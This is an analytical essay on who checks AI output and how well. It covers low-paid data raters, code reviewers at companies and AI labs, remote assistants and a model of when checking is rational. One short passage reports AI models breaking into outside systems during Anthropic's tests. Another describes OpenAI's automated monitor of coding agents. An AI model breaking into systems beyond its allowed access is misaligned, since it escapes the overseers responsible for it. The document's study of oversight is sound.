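The workers were more positive about the job itself than these figures suggest. Many liked working from home at hours they chose, and some had illnesses or caring duties that ruled out an ordinary job. They took pride in improving the models but, like the Indian software testers, objected to how companies treated them. In 2024, half a dozen people who had worked at GlobalLogic similarly told the Christian Science Monitor that the company did not treat them as respected professionals. One of them, a Dr Harbin,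 compared the job to grading a high-school paper that the pupil had plagiarised from the internet.

Their jobs are also easy to end. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, in at least two rounds of layoffs within one month in 2025. A few months earlier, GlobalLogic workers had published a letter demanding fairer pay and job security. Raters who remember that the layoffs followed the letter may hesitate to challenge an instruction, though the timing doesn't prove retaliation.

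### Kenya and Cameroon

Data workers in Kenya often earn just a few dollars a day, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day labelling every frame of pornographic videos for an AI data company, then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and looser non-disclosure agreements. Software does much of the managing in this industry, and labellers cannot see how it works, so a worker with a question about a rule may have no supervisor to ask.

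Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, shows how heavily a contractor can depend on one buyer. It labelled data for clients including Meta and OpenAI. In April 2026 Meta ended a contract that Sama had tried to keep. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) describes the redundancy notices that followed. Former workers had repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and the psychological harm of viewing graphic material. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in November the company told creditors it was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed the lawsuits. Losing Meta's business presumably hurt it too. The workers' legal claims fell on the contractor, which had much less money than the companies that used the labels.

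Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes many highly educated young people in Yaoundé, Cameroon's capital, who annotate data for international platforms for miserable pay and without any rights. One of them, a student the article calls Boris, spent his evenings for months in a cramped internet café near the university, where an old generator kept the connection running during power cuts. Someone like Boris may be quite capable of catching errors. His pay reflects the alternatives open to him in Yaoundé more than the difficulty of the work.

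### Lawyers, doctors and engineers

A second group of raters earns far more. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, a Silicon Valley company valued at $10 billion, that recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more to review AI-generated work, evaluate answers and demonstrate how they approach problems. This looks like evidence against the argument, because the companies apparently consider checking worth paying for.

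*The AI Training Rate Card*, published by AITraining.jobs, compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised on job boards between 7 November and 4 December 2026. These rates do not measure what workers earned, and an advertised job may offer few hours or none.

| Field | Highest platform median, advertised | Lowest platform median, advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance together, roles open to US residents | $300 (Surge AI) | $24 (Volga Partners) |
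| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps may arise because the platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the typical kind of work. Some individual listings offer even more, with rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026).

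The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour. So either many of the contractors earn well below the headline rates or they get little work at those rates, and probably both are true.

The work is also insecure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a precarious business in which even elite workers are expendable. The platforms are intermediaries between professionals and AI companies, so a lawyer may never deal directly with the company that uses her ratings. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week says that effective pay on Outlier fell from about $50 an hour to about $20, and that some workers reported 40 hours of unpaid preparation.

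The clearest pay cut happened at Mercor in November 2025, although it affected generalists, not highly paid experts. At its peak, Mercor's Musen project for Meta employed about 5,000 people. Business Insider saw an email telling them that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". Futurism's *Short Changed* quotes a contractor who says managers had kept stressing that the client was happy and that the work would last until the end of the year. Soon after the email, Mercor offered contractors places on a similar project called Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor said Nova would bring steadier work and allow longer hours. A contractor who moved across said the tasks were nearly identical, while Mercor's head of communications called the workers' claims "inaccurate", according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

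Whether $150 an hour gives a rater high status depends partly on whose respect we mean. A cardiologist who rates chatbot answers already has high status from her work as a cardiologist. Her rate mostly reflects what it takes to attract someone who could earn good money elsewhere. To find out whether rating itself has gained respect, we would want to know whether AI engineers change their plans when she objects, and whether her hospital colleagues are impressed by the work or think of it as a side job.

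One rater with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees, except for one task. Non-disclosure agreements keep raters from describing their work in detail, which makes it harder to build a reputation, and a Digitive worker complained that this hurts résumés. A scientist who spends two years improving a famous model may have less to show for it than one who publishes a minor paper.

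Some experts have more influence than ordinary raters. A lawyer who demonstrates how to approach a contract dispute helps set the standard that a model learns from. This work is closer to writing the criteria than to applying them, and it is partly production, so the high rates don't prove that companies value checking itself. It is unclear whether the same platform pays the same lawyer as much to grade an answer as to write one, because the rate card's broad categories don't separate the two tasks.

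### Why most raters earn little

AI companies may pay raters a $15 wage because they see rating as low-status work, but the same wage could have at least three other causes.

A large supply of willing workers would keep pay down even if everyone admired the work. The supply includes graduates in Yaoundé and many Americans. Bianet lists professionals who have been through layoffs, underemployed writers and holders of new advanced degrees who face a brutal job market. Supply also explains why lawyers are paid more than generalists, since lawyers are scarcer and have better alternatives.

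Difficulty matters too, because fewer people can find the flaw in a legal argument than can say which of two search results is more useful. But it doesn't explain why a company would pay experts more and then give them the same work as people without advanced degrees, as the rater with the PhD described. It might explain some of the gap between platforms, because one platform's "law" tasks may be much harder than another's.

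The third possibility is the buyers' bargaining power, and changes in pay are better evidence of it than pay levels. If the contractor's description is right, the move from Musen to Nova cut pay by 24 percent for almost the same tasks. The work didn't become that much easier in a few days, and Mercor's opinion of it is unlikely to have fallen that quickly. Mercor could cut the rate because thousands of people had just lost their project and needed another.

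AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that raters who worked on Google's search engine won a pay rise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14, after organising with the union. Unions tend to emphasise their own part in pay rises, and wages in other American jobs were also rising at the time. Still, the rise suggests that the employer could have afforded to pay more earlier, and that pressure from workers could raise pay without raising the job's status.

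Powerful buyers and a large supply of workers explain most of what we know about raters' pay, and low status adds rather little. Low status may explain more about the other ways companies treat raters.

A company can pay raters $15 an hour because many people apply, but that doesn't explain why it would ignore a rater who says an instruction is wrong, since the information would help the company. Low regard for raters could explain it, if managers assume that someone earning $15 an hour has nothing to teach them. Cost could also explain it, because the company would have to pay someone to read thousands of queries to find the few that matter.

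An experiment could separate these accounts better than more wage surveys. Researchers could ask managers at AI companies to set pay, time limits and appeal rights for a task, telling some that the worker writes answers and others that the worker grades them. The difficulty, qualifications and number of applicants would be the same for both. If managers offered graders less, low regard for checking would be the most likely reason. If offers changed only when researchers varied the number of applicants, supply would be the better explanation. To test bargaining power, researchers could compare similar raters in places where one company buys most of the work and places where several compete for it.

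A company could also test whether it spends too little on rating by its own standards. It could give a random half of its raters twice as long per task, train one model on each half's ratings, and compare the models' errors. If the improvement was worth the extra wages and managers still refused the extra time, cost would not explain their refusal. The company would need to show them the results before anyone blamed low regard for the work, because they might not know about the benefit.

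The reason raters are paid little may not matter much for the quality of their ratings. A rater with five minutes and no one to ask works under the same limits whether pay is low because people look down on the work or because many people compete for it. But the reason does affect the remedy, since greater respect for raters wouldn't raise their wages much if thousands of other people would still do the job for less.

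### Raters seldom have the power to stop a release

Rating shapes how a model behaves, but it usually isn't human oversight, because overseers need the power to change or stop the system and raters usually lack it. If a rater marks an answer as dangerous, the company can combine that rating with thousands of others, give it little weight or leave it out, and the rater may never learn which it did.

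One GlobalLogic worker on a Google project told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the models were unreliable and that companies "shouldn't be rolling these things out". She may have been wrong, since a rater who spends all day looking at bad answers could come to think the whole model is worse than it is. But even if she was right, she had no way to delay the launch. She advised users to double-check everything.

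Doubling her pay or giving her a medical degree would not have changed this. Better conditions would not give anyone a new power to reject the model, though they might produce better training data and so a model that makes fewer mistakes.

Ratings can still affect oversight indirectly when a company uses them to decide whether a model is ready to launch. An executive who can stop the launch may see only an average score. Raters who lack the time to check properly, and have no way to report that, may all miss the same kind of error. The score will then look good, and the executive will have no reason to stop the launch.

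## Who reviews AI output inside companies and AI labs

Unlike raters, who usually can't stop the model they rate, people who review AI output inside a company can usually block it, at least on paper, because a report or code change needs their approval before anyone uses it. If low regard for checking pushes this work down the ranks, review would be shifting from senior to junior staff as AI output grows.

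Tate and Yang, writing in May 2026, fear that the low status of checking work will erode human oversight of AI output. The specialists they describe could not keep up with the volume of AI text and sometimes had to "let it go", while managers expected faster work from fewer people. A senior manager at a large multinational told them the goal was to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the amount of work stayed the same, each remaining engineer would be responsible for four times as much of it.

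Their evidence is thin, though. Tate and Yang held an industry panel for business students and talked to firms, and they only predict that juniors who are more trusting may replace exhausted specialists. The prediction also conflicts somewhat with their remark that firms are dismissing junior staff or not hiring them, because a firm with few juniors can't give them much review work. It could still come true if the replacements are mid-career staff who know less than the specialists who left.

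Their estimate measures the share of the effort that now falls on reviewers, not the hours they work. Suppose a report used to take 40 hours to draft and 10 to review. If AI cuts the drafting to two hours and the review still takes 10, the reviewer's share rises from 20 to 83 percent, but the reviewer works no longer than before. Reviewers are overloaded by the number of reports, and by drafts that need more correction than a colleague's would.

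### Open-source projects

Open-source software is a better test, because projects publicly record who wrote and who reviewed each change. A contributor proposes a change in a "pull request". Someone with permission to alter the project's code then accepts it, asks for revisions or rejects it.

GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, came out in June 2021 as a limited preview for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) treated the launch as a natural experiment. They followed Microsoft-owned projects from July 2020 to July 2022 and compared those in the five languages with those in languages the preview did not officially support, such as Java and C++. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, Copilot caused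 any gap that opened after the launch.

Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7 percent more new lines of code, and their pull requests needed 2.4 percent more revision. The extra code came mainly from people who had contributed little before. The least active quarter of contributors submitted 17.7 percent more pull requests. The most active quarter, whom Xu and colleagues call core contributors, made 19 percent fewer changes of their own and reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests.

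So review moved towards experienced contributors, probably because projects let only people they trust accept changes, and a tired maintainer can't leave the decision to a newcomer who lacks that permission. Maintainers don't seem to review because they enjoy it. Xu and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which contributors said housekeeping tasks took more of their time than they wanted.

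The increase in reviewing is small, about 10 extra pull requests a year for a core contributor who already reviewed 166. The evidence for it is also weak, because in the model that pools all contributors, the difference between core contributors and the rest is significant only at the loose 10 percent level. The fall in their own coding is uncertain too, because Xu and colleagues identified the core by how much people had written before Copilot, and someone who has had an unusually busy year tends to write less in the next one. That tendency would not explain the extra reviewing and, if anything, should reduce it.

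In 2021, Copilot completed lines and short functions, but AI agents now write whole pull requests. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries about these pull requests. Respondents wanted to know why the change was needed, how it had been tested, and who would maintain it once it was merged. They didn't reject pull requests simply because an AI had written them. When the submitter leaves these questions open, the reviewer has to answer them, which can take a lot of extra work even if the change is correct. Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt".

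Many AI-written changes get no review, according to research that Rahman and colleagues cite. Where review does happen, other AI agents do a substantial part of it, and the people involved often steer the agent rather than examine its code independently. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests from agents than from humans. Some of these changes may have been too trivial to need a comment. Still, when a senior reviewer is unavailable, the usual substitute seems to be an AI agent or no one. The argument's second step leaves this out.

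Maintainers have also protected their time by discouraging or restricting submissions. The cURL project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after AI-generated vulnerability reports overwhelmed it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 74 percent of those policies required human involvement. Such measures protect the quality of review but may deprive newcomers of a chance to learn. In another study they cite, projects accepted one-time contributors' changes at a rate 18 percent lower than the researchers estimated they otherwise would have.

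### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported a rule at Amazon that would have deliberately assigned review to more senior staff. According to Techzine's summary of the report, junior and mid-level engineers would have needed a senior engineer's permission before making AI-assisted code changes. The story followed several outages, including one of nearly six hours in which shoppers could not complete purchases or see prices.

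In its public response, Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

Amazon does seem to have added some checks. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) relays CNBC's account of an internal note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure. Treadwell wrote that the company would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the site's most critical parts. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, describes temporary practices for about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. These accounts are compatible with Amazon's denial if the checks applied to important systems regardless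 of AI use or the engineer's rank.

The senior-approval rule is therefore weak evidence that review is moving to more senior staff. The extra friction is better evidence that visible, expensive failures can make a company spend more on checking. Roytburg reports that Amazon was cutting staff at the time, with about 14,000 corporate layoffs in October 2025, mostly of middle managers, and another 16,000 in January.

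A senior engineer's approval might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon connects with AI tools. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. To catch this, a senior colleague would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date, which the engineer's change might not have revealed.

How long reviewers keep checking carefully depends partly on what their company rewards. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) shares a memo that tells Amazon's engineers it is best to measure long-term outcomes. The memo calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, but adds that they have so far correlated well with results. If managers stop counting reviews, engineers have less reason to approve changes quickly. But judging people by outcomes may do little to reward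 careful reviewers, since the outages they prevent are hard to see.

### Fewer junior engineers

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI coding tools broke the engineering career ladder* that AI is reducing demand for junior developers, and asks where future senior engineers will come from. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. AI may not be the whole cause, since technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose.

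In the short run, having fewer juniors means that senior people do more of the reviewing. The long-run effect looks worse. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes an MIT study which argues that people learn to verify work through experience, and that AI is taking over the entry-level tasks that used to provide it. For example, an engineer may recognise that a change will fail under heavy traffic because one of her own once did, while someone who has only approved an agent's code has had fewer chances to learn this.

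If that is right, less capable people could end up reviewing even if no manager delegates the work to them. In ten years, reviewers might still hold senior titles but have written far less code than today's senior engineers. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI sign-off is enough for most code changes, is more optimistic about training. It proposes that agents explain each change as it is added, more fully than a busy senior engineer would. Good explanations would probably help beginners understand a project, but it is much less certain that they would help beginners find mistakes in the work of the agent that wrote them.

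### When the checker already knows the answer

Judging by the Norwegian newsrooms, a checker's knowledge of the material may matter more than rank. Reporters at the daily Bergens Tidende publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The newspaper doesn't let AI write the stories, only short versions that the reporters then check. Trattner reports that the editor's check afterwards adds another minute or two. About one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter thinks is the main point. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in a short version.

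The development editor, Jan Stian Vold, guessed both the times and the figure of one in ten. At the slow end of his estimates, the two checks together take about four minutes, roughly as long as a reporter needs to write the short version by hand. The newspaper still saves time if an editor would also have looked at a hand-written version.

Reporters can quickly check a summary of their own story because they already know what it should contain. In an article that the Kansas Press Association republished, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh cites a review of 86 studies which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. A reporter who spent the morning writing about a ferry company will notice at once if the summary names the wrong ferry. An outsider would have to read the whole story first, and would still not know whether the story was right.

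The arrangement also avoids the status problem, because the reporter is still the author of the story and correcting its summary is a small part of finishing it. Nobody has to check AI output full time. But this works only where a person has done the underlying work. A specialist who receives one of the 50-page reports that Tate and Yang describe must first work out what it should have contained.

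The task may also be unusually easy for the AI. Vold says that hallucinations almost never occur in these summaries. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at the newspaper's owner, Schibsted Media, told Trattner that they were "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. Trattner points out that they can both be right. A narrow task may produce fewer errors, or a checker who knows the material may notice them faster, and his interviews can't separate these explanations.

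Office workers report that their checks take much longer. The table combines surveys described by Accounting Today and Trattner. Sage sells accounting software, Foxit sells document software, and Workday sells personnel software. BetterUp is a coaching company that worked with Stanford researchers.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Finance professionals | 48% spend 15 hours or more a week on verification, and 19% spend more than 30 |
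| Foxit | Executives | AI saves 4 hours 36 minutes a week, and checking it takes 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Foxit | Other users | AI saves 3 hours 36 minutes a week, and checking it takes 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Workday | 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies | About 37% of the time saved goes on correcting or rewriting poor output |
| BetterUp and Stanford | 1,150 full-time US employees | 40% had received "workslop", AI text that looks finished but isn't, in the past month, and each piece took nearly two hours to deal with |

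We shouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, because most of these companies sell products they can present as a solution, and people are bad at estimating how AI affects their time. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than today's, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

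The surveys are more useful for seeing who does the checking. In Foxit's survey, executives spend half an hour a week more on it than other users do. BetterUp and Stanford's respondents said that 40 percent of workslop passed between colleagues of equal rank, 18 percent went from staff to their managers, and 16 percent went from managers to their teams or came from higher up. People at every level therefore have to sort out bad AI text, and the work doesn't clearly fall more on junior staff.

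### Reviewers at AI companies

AI companies are an important case because their employees know the models' weaknesses well and a mistake in their code can reach millions of people. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). Engineers still choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge. Xu and colleagues quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in January 2025 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it.

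So these companies describe their code reviewers as engineers, unlike the contractors who rate their models' answers. This counts only partly against the argument's second step, because "engineer" can mean a new graduate or someone with 20 years' experience. The job title also doesn't show how many changes each reviewer reads in a day, or whether anyone objects when they delay one.

Reviewers probably have a heavy workload. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If engineers review one another's changes, the average engineer also has eight times as much code to review. They can spend some of the time they used to spend typing on review, but few could review eight times as much code that way. They must read the rest more quickly or have software review it.

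Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* confirms that review had become a bottleneck. Before the company introduced a team of AI reviewers, 16 percent of its pull requests received substantive comments. Many of the others may have been fine. But HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports a retrospective analysis in which the AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. Some excellent engineers had missed those bugs. Overload or difficulty probably explains this better than low status, since the reviewers were respected colleagues.

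Anthropic advises its customers to have AI make the same set of passes over every pull request and rank what it finds by severity, while engineers judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Like audit partners, the engineers keep the prestigious part of checking and depend on the earlier search for problems.

Reviewing what an agent did is a different job from reviewing the code it wrote. OpenAI uses an automated monitor to watch the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK reports that over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of agent sessions and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations. Many of those conversations came from employees deliberately provoking the agents as a test. OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the alerts.

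A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team could examine carefully. That seems a sensible use of scarce attention. But fewer than one session in 10,000 produced an alert, so the quality of the oversight depends mostly on the monitor. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, and some they had not. This is reassuring about the problems employees noticed, but we can't infer from it how many problems both the employees and the monitor missed. We also can't tell from the team names how senior the reviewers are, or whether any of them work for a contractor.

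Anthropic has also held back some work until a person can review it. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise and earn rewards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of this training has resumed, but some high-risk environments will stay paused until someone can review them manually. A shortage of reviewers is therefore delaying the company's own research, which suggests that it wants more than a formal sign-off.

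An AI company can be much more distant from the people it relies on outside its engineering teams. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes about 50,000 people who gave human feedback on Anthropic's models. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of the vendors lacked screening that could stop even less capable malicious users. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off, in these conversations, the company's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. The setting also switched off logging, so nothing sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer.

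For almost a year, nobody was checking conversations in which tens of thousands of outsiders had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. This shows how unevenly a company can distribute its attention, but it doesn't show that low-status reviewers miss errors, because the outsiders were rating models and the failure was technical.

### Remote assistance from the Philippines

Some companies send a form of oversight to countries with lower wages. When a Waymo driverless car's software can't interpret a situation, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, the car can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers. The software keeps control of the driving and does not have to follow the advice. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of these assistants work in the Philippines.

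Outside the rating industry, this is the clearest example of checking moving to lower-paid workers, although cost explains the move just as well as low regard for the work does. The move need not make checking worse, since an assistant who answers such questions all day may judge a blocked lane better than a better-paid engineer in California who rarely sees one. But poor connections or unfamiliar American road signs could lead the assistant to make more mistakes. Waymo could find out by showing the same recorded scenes to assistants in both countries and comparing their mistakes.

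The assistants are limited more by their authority than by their location. They help when the software detects a difficulty and sends them a request. If it misreads a scene with high confidence and sends no request, they get no chance to correct it. Moving them all to Arizona would still leave them closer to advisers than to overseers.

### Responsibility without authority

A reviewer can have the formal power to reject an output and still be unable to use that power in practice. David Woods's "responsibility-authority double bind" describes this problem. In an AI-written report, the model has already chosen the evidence, the structure and what to leave out. The reviewer may change any of this, but a thorough change would mean redoing the work, and the schedule doesn't allow time for that. If she approves the report and it turns out to be wrong, she is held responsible.

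Feigh cites research on AI-generated suggestions which found that people are less likely to fix a mistake they have identified when the fix takes more work. A specialist might correct a wrong date on page 12 but knowingly approve a flawed assumption on page 3, because correcting it would mean rewriting everything that follows.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to handle a confusing emergency within seconds, and much of the public discussion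 then focused on their mistakes.

Amazon's account of its outage fits Elish's description slightly. The company says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and describes a user error by an engineering team, although the engineer was following an AI tool's bad advice. But Amazon also blames its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have, and it updated its guidance. The account would fit much better if it put all the blame on the engineer.

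The writer Cory Doctorow suggests that some employers want this arrangement. In discussions of automation, a "centaur" is a person whom a machine assists, like a human head on a horse's body. Doctorow's "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine and has to keep up with it. He imagines a hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists and has the rest approve an AI's readings at high speed. Their job is partly to catch the AI's errors and partly to take the blame for any they miss.

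If Doctorow is right about an employer, adding reviewers' names to more documents would only spread the blame. But the motive he attributes to employers is hard to establish, and a hospital that simply overestimated the AI would look much the same from outside. Blaming the reviewer also may not protect the employer very well. Tate and Yang point out that the law treats AI tools as property, which can't owe duties to anyone, and that responsibility most often falls on the organisation using the tool. A firm that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to give its reviewers enough time to find them.

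These accounts could also apply to senior reviewers. Tate and Yang's specialists are senior and knowledgeable, and they still let problems pass. Radiologists and airline pilots have high status, but that doesn't slow down the machines they monitor or give them more information about them. So oversight could become nominal even if experienced people keep doing it, and assigning a company's best engineers to review doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

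Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes advisory reviews from effective gates, which helps to identify who has real authority in software. A change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection in an advisory review, while an effective gate stops a rejected change until someone deals with the rejection. Jarmak recommends testing the gate by experiment and assigning responsibility only to people who have control. A company could have a reviewer reject a harmless change shortly before a deadline and see whether it still goes out. It could also look at how the reviewer's manager reacts, since software can enforce a rejection but can't protect the reviewer.

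## Why a capable checker may rationally skip the check

A reviewer who can find an error and has the authority to stop it may still decide that looking for it isn't worth the effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this decision mathematically. The worker in the model knows how often the AI is right and weighs her own gains and losses, so when she sometimes decides to pass its work on unread, the reason is neither laziness nor excessive trust in the AI.

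### The worker's choice

The worker has one task and decides whether to hand it to the AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. If she finds an error, she discards the AI's answer and does the task herself. Gains, losses and costs are all in the same arbitrary unit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Probability that she hands the task to the AI | She chooses, from 0 to 1 |
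| s | Effort she spends on verifying | She chooses, from 0 to 1 |
| p_w | Chance that she succeeds when she does the task herself | 0.75 |
| p_a | Chance that the AI succeeds | 0.65 |
| b | Her personal gain if the task succeeds | 8, then 4 |
| ℓ | Her personal loss if it fails | 6, then 1 |
| α | Verification reliability, or how good she is at finding AI errors | 1 |
| β | Execution efficiency, or how cheaply she can do the task herself | 0.5 |
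| C_w | Her cost of doing the task, 5(1 − β) | 2.5 |
| C_a | Cost of having the AI do it | 0 |
| C_v(s) | Her cost of verifying with effort s | s |
| φ(s) | Detection function: the chance that effort s exposes an AI error, if there is one | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |

The detection function rises quickly and then flattens, because the first minutes of checking expose the obvious mistakes. When α is 1, an effort of 0.25 catches a third of the errors, 0.5 catches half, and the maximum effort of 1 catches only two-thirds.

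If she hands the task over, her chance of success is

p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Either the AI gets it right, or it gets it wrong and she notices and then does the task correctly herself. What she gains from checking is the "verification surplus":

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

The square bracket is the value to her of catching an error. Turning a failure into a success is worth b + ℓ, since she gains b and avoids losing ℓ, but she succeeds only with probability p_w, and redoing the work costs C_w. The formula multiplies this value by the probability that an error exists and she finds it, then subtracts the cost of looking. She chooses the effort that maximizes Φ. Only the sum b + ℓ affects that effort, so a reward for success motivates her as much as an equal penalty for failure.

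### A worked example

Suppose she gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. Catching an error is then worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The AI is wrong 35 percent of the time, and 0.35 × 8 = 2.8, so

Φ(s) = 2.8 × [1 − 1/(1 + 2s)] − s

She gains from more effort until the benefit of a little extra, 5.6/(1 + 2s)², falls to 1, the amount each unit of effort subtracts from her payoff. That happens when 1 + 2s = √5.6 ≈ 2.37, so her optimal effort, s, is about 0.68. She then catches 1 − 1/2.37, or about 58 percent, of the AI's errors, and the chance of success is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.58 × 0.75, or about 80 percent. Checking also gives her the highest expected payoff, 4.0, compared with 3.1 if she passes on the AI's answer unchecked and 2.0 if she does the task by hand.

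Now suppose she gains only 4 from success and loses only 1 from failure. Catching an error is worth 5 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 1.25, and the AI errs 35 percent of the time, which gives 0.35 × 1.25 = 0.4375. The first bit of checking effort brings a benefit of 2 × 0.4375 = 0.875 per unit of cost, and later effort brings less, so she does best by not checking at all. She still prefers the AI, which gives her a payoff of 2.25, to doing the work by hand, which gives her 0.25. Success therefore falls to 65 percent, ten points below her unaided rate, although her skill hasn't changed.

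Under the same formulas, she starts checking once b + ℓ exceeds about 5.2, but success doesn't return to 75 percent until b + ℓ reaches about 8.3. Between those values she checks, but the results are still worse than before she had the AI.

A novice may skip the check even with a lot at stake. With the stakes still at 8 and 6, the first bit of effort brings a benefit of 5.6α, where α is her verification reliability. When α is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18, that benefit is too little to justify the effort, and she doesn't check at all. At an α of 0.2 she checks a little, catches fewer than 6 percent of the errors and succeeds about 66 percent of the time. She needs an α of about 0.47 to match her unaided success rate of 75 percent. A real novice would probably also be slower and less accurate at redoing the task, which makes catching an error worth even less to her.

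### Sudden changes in behaviour

Her checking effort falls gradually to zero as her stakes or her skill decline, but her decision about whether to use the AI at all can change suddenly. Her payoff is linear in d, so she does best by handing over either every such task or none, and a tiny change in her circumstances can switch her from one to the other.

One example is a worker with stakes of 8 and 6 and an α of 0.1 who never finds checking worthwhile. Using the AI lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces her expected value by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, but it spares her the effort of doing the task. If that effort amounts to 1.39, she does the task by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time, but if it amounts to 1.41, she passes on the AI's answer unread and her success rate drops abruptly to 65 percent.

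A better AI can make this worse. If the AI becomes right 70 percent of the time, the switching point falls from 1.4 to 0.7. A worker at 1 on this scale used to do the task by hand, but now she gives it to the AI and doesn't check the result, so her success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent. Huang and colleagues show that the switch is more gradual if relying on the AI has drawbacks that grow with heavier use, but quality still falls.

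### How well the model fits real checkers

The model is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. It covers one worker and one task, and leaves out learning and the loss of skill. Huang and colleagues also fit it to data from a clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician alone got all 14 possible conditions right in 17 of 38 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors, but the two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without the AI could easily be chance. The clinician also spent longer on each case with the AI, and the model shows a time saving only after subtracting the estimated time spent on the computer interface.

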